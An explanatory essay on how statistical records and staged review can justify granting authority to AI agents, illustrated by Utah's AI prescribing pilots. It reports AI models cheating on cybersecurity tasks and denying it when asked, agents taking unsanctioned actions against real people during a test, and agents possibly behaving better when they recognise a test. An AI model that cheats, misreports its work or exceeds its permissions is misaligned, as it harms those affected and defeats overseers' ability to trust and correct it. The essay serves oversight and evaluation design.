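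Even closely related models can behave differently. Gray Swan gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon a rate of 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, though GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol have similar rates, at 0.8% and 1.1%. An operator can't tell from a version number whether a new version will behave like the old one. The two usually share a lot, so discarding the whole record at every update would be too strict. She could instead rerun a few hundred old tasks on the new version before restoring its authority.

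An average can also hide where the failures are. A rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios could come from a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Most users would then have little reason to worry, but anyone whose work resembles that one scenario would face a risk far higher than 0.8%.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a warning that cheating when little is at stake is a bad sign for more serious work. This seems right, but good behaviour on low-stakes tasks is weaker evidence of good behaviour on serious ones. The model may have had little reason to cheat, as with the harbour agent, which had no forbidden shortcut to take.

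### Failures nobody noticed

A clean record means only that nobody found a failure. If reviewers notice a share v of failures, the upper bound becomes

p ≈ 3 ÷ (v × n)

After seeing no failures in 300 tasks, a reviewer who notices 89% of failures can put the true failure rate at no more than about 1.1%. A reviewer who notices only 13.6% can put it at no more than about 7.4%. A poor check therefore lets more failures through and makes the record look better than it is.

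If an operator's check has found nothing in 300 tasks, it probably catches failures in no more than 1% of tasks, and she may be right that it isn't worth her time. But a poor check could still be missing failures in another 6.4%, so she needs a better one before she drops the old one.

Asking an agent whether it broke the rules is a poor substitute for checking what it did. AISI tested five advanced models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. It used an automated monitor to read each model's full reasoning and actions, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

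The amount of cheating an audit finds can depend heavily on how closely people look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. When they weren't told not to cheat, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they honestly solved only 26.1%. Earlier audits of the same benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. Those audits covered different samples, so closer reading may not explain the whole gap. The 0.3% figure came from NIST, a US government standards agency, which had people confirm each case its software flagged. NIST warned that the software could have missed other cases.

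### Conduct in tests and in use

Most of these figures come from tests, and an agent may behave differently at work. In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues reported no confirmed sabotage by four advanced models in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. In July, during a routine AISI cybersecurity test, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, in some cases against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such instances across 122 attempts and knew of no resulting real-world harm, according to its technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

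The two results are consistent because the tests covered different kinds of conduct. But anyone who had taken the April result as evidence of good behaviour in general would have been badly surprised in July, as AISI was. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had not anticipated how far the agents would go, and had not thought that models trained to behave well needed explicit instructions against such conduct. The tasks also had no apparent solution because of a setup error. Even 300 clean runs on solvable tasks would not show what an agent does when a task is impossible.

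The July figures are a poor guide to ordinary use as well. AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. An office assistant with its filters on would probably behave better. But it is unclear how far the model understood that the people it was acting against were real, so it is hard to say whether this counts as behavior in a test or in actual use.

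AISI returned to the incident in October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why the model Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned attack and draws broader lessons. Explaining one failure doesn't show how often to expect others at work, though. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, operators will see worse conduct in their own work than in the tests, and more tests of the same kind won't show how much worse. Tests drawn from real jobs, with real files and ordinary instructions, would help because the agent would find them harder to distinguish from real work.

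### Testing software more than people

One fair objection is that people get authority on much less evidence. A doctor who writes 20 prescriptions a day, 250 days a year, needs six years to write 30,000, and nobody reviews them all. Human colleagues also hide mistakes and behave better when someone is watching. A software agent can complete thousands of test cases overnight and log every step. Its developer can also replay a failure with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a failed surgery.

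AI models are already tested far more than any employee would tolerate. In one contest in November 2026, Gray Swan had 4,508 people try to make models break their rules. They made 5.7 million attempts in 12 days, more than 200,000 per model on average, and about 2.8% succeeded. Results like these can rule out failure rates that would take a human career to measure, at least for the kinds of attack the contestants tried.

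This advantage is strongest for narrow tasks with answers that software or a reviewer can check. It helps less with the problem that an agent may behave differently in use than in tests, because even a million test cases share whatever makes them recognisable as tests. We also have much more experience of how competent people, such as doctors, handle situations their exams left out than of how a new model handles situations its tests left out.

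Autonomous teammates also differ from human colleagues in that many of them can be copies of one model. A thousand doctors who are each wrong 1% of the time will mostly be wrong about different patients, but a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake with the same kind of patient on the same day. One flaw can therefore cause far more loss than one bad decision, and a sensible comparison with human colleagues has to allow for that.

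### Staged authority in Utah

A pilot in Utah grants an AI system authority in stages as its record grows. In October 2026, the state approved the system, made by the company Nolla Health, to prescribe acne treatments with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Adults send photographs of their face and answer medical questions. The system can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and doesn't cover severe acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

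Physicians approve the first 100 prescriptions before patients receive them. They review later ones after the fact, up to about the 500th, and from then on check a weekly sample. If reviewers found no failures at all, and would have noticed any that occurred, the rule of three would give these bounds:

| Stage | Physicians' role | Clean cases reviewed | Highest failure rate that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
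| 1 | Approve every prescription in advance | 100 | 3% |
| 2 | Review every prescription afterwards | 500 in total | 0.6% |
| 3 | Check a sample | 100 in a month (assumed) | 3% for that month |

The last row assumes that the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check a tenth of them. If the failure rate rose to 1%, about ten patients a month would get a wrong prescription, and more than a third of the time the month's sample would include none of those prescriptions. Sampling over several months can confirm that a system's failure rate has stayed steady, but it is slow to detect a sudden change.

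Accounts of the stages differ. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, counts prescriptions, while ASCO AI in Oncology counts patients. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes a stricter first stage, in which two physicians independently approve each prescription, and a later sample of at least 10% each month. If two reviewers each notice 60% of failures and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will notice 84%.

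The state also doesn't require a perfect record. To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should block the prescription. A system that disagrees with physicians in 5 of 100 cases could have a true disagreement rate of about 10%. But a disagreement isn't necessarily an error, since two good doctors may choose different creams. In another Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides say that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

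Hard stops matter more, and the first 100 patients may provide little evidence about them. If five were pregnant and the system blocked all five, it could still miss up to 45% of pregnant patients. The office wants such limits to be fixed rules in the software, so engineers can test them on thousands of invented patients instead of waiting for more pregnant patients to apply. But those tests can't catch a patient who doesn't know she is pregnant.

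The delegation rule suggests why the design is reasonable for acne. Suppose a poor choice of cream costs $300 in discomfort and a further appointment, and a physician's review costs $5 and catches 80% of poor choices. At a failure rate of 3%, each review saves up to $7.20. At 0.6%, it saves up to $1.44, which is less than the review costs. For a drug that could kill someone, the same 500 clean cases would justify almost no authority. The Utah Office of AI Policy is likewise more reluctant to test uses in which a mistake could do serious or lasting damage.

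Utah requires more evidence when the stakes are higher. For a pilot in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Agreement on all 1,250 would lower the upper bound to 0.24%. The Doctronic agreement now also accounts for differences between tasks. That pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250. Before the change, a long record with blood pressure pills could have given the system authority over a drug it had rarely prescribed.

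Critics doubt that the early evidence was good enough. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the 14 board members signed the letter. An official statement that a pilot has had no serious safety incidents in three months isn't enough to show that it is safe, because the incident rate that record can rule out depends on how many prescriptions the AI handled and how many of them somebody examined. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* cites an analysis that called for independent evaluation and public reporting of results, and the state has since begun a third-party evaluation.

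The consumer group Public Citizen makes a different objection in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), arguing that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". They do, but continuous review can become careless, because a physician who approves hundreds of suitable creams in a row has little reason to keep looking closely. Reviewing 100 prescriptions carefully, with a few deliberately wrong ones mixed in to measure how many the physician catches, could provide better evidence than reviewing 1,000 quickly.

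### Taking authority back

Moving authority back requires a trigger, preferably one agreed on before anything goes wrong. In Utah, companies must report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. The Utah Office of AI Policy says this pauses the system's authority and returns every prescription to human review. In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the office also asks applicants how they would return to an earlier stage if results got worse.

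Gradual decline is harder to act on, because one bad case in a sample could be chance. Suppose the state accepts a failure rate of 0.6% and physicians check 100 prescriptions a month. If the rate hasn't changed, a month's sample will contain three or more failures only about once in 44 months, so three would be a reasonable trigger for returning to full review. But if the rate jumps to 3%, the sample has only a 58% chance of reaching that trigger in the first month, during which about 30 patients would get a wrong prescription. Patients' complaints and pharmacists' queries might reveal the problem sooner.

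The system should go back at least one stage when it gets a new model, a new group of patients or a longer list of drugs, even if it hasn't failed. These changes make its old record less relevant, so it should stay at the earlier stage until reviewers have seen enough new cases. A breach of a rule also needs a stronger response than an ordinary mistake, because a low average error rate is little help in predicting when the system will break a rule again.

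A system can regain authority fairly quickly after an ordinary mistake. One failure in 500 cases raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.6% to about 0.95%, and roughly 290 further clean cases would bring it back to 0.6%. After a missed hard stop, engineers would have to find the cause, fix it and show that the system now blocks the patient it missed. Counting clean cases would be the wrong test, because most patients would never trigger the faulty rule.
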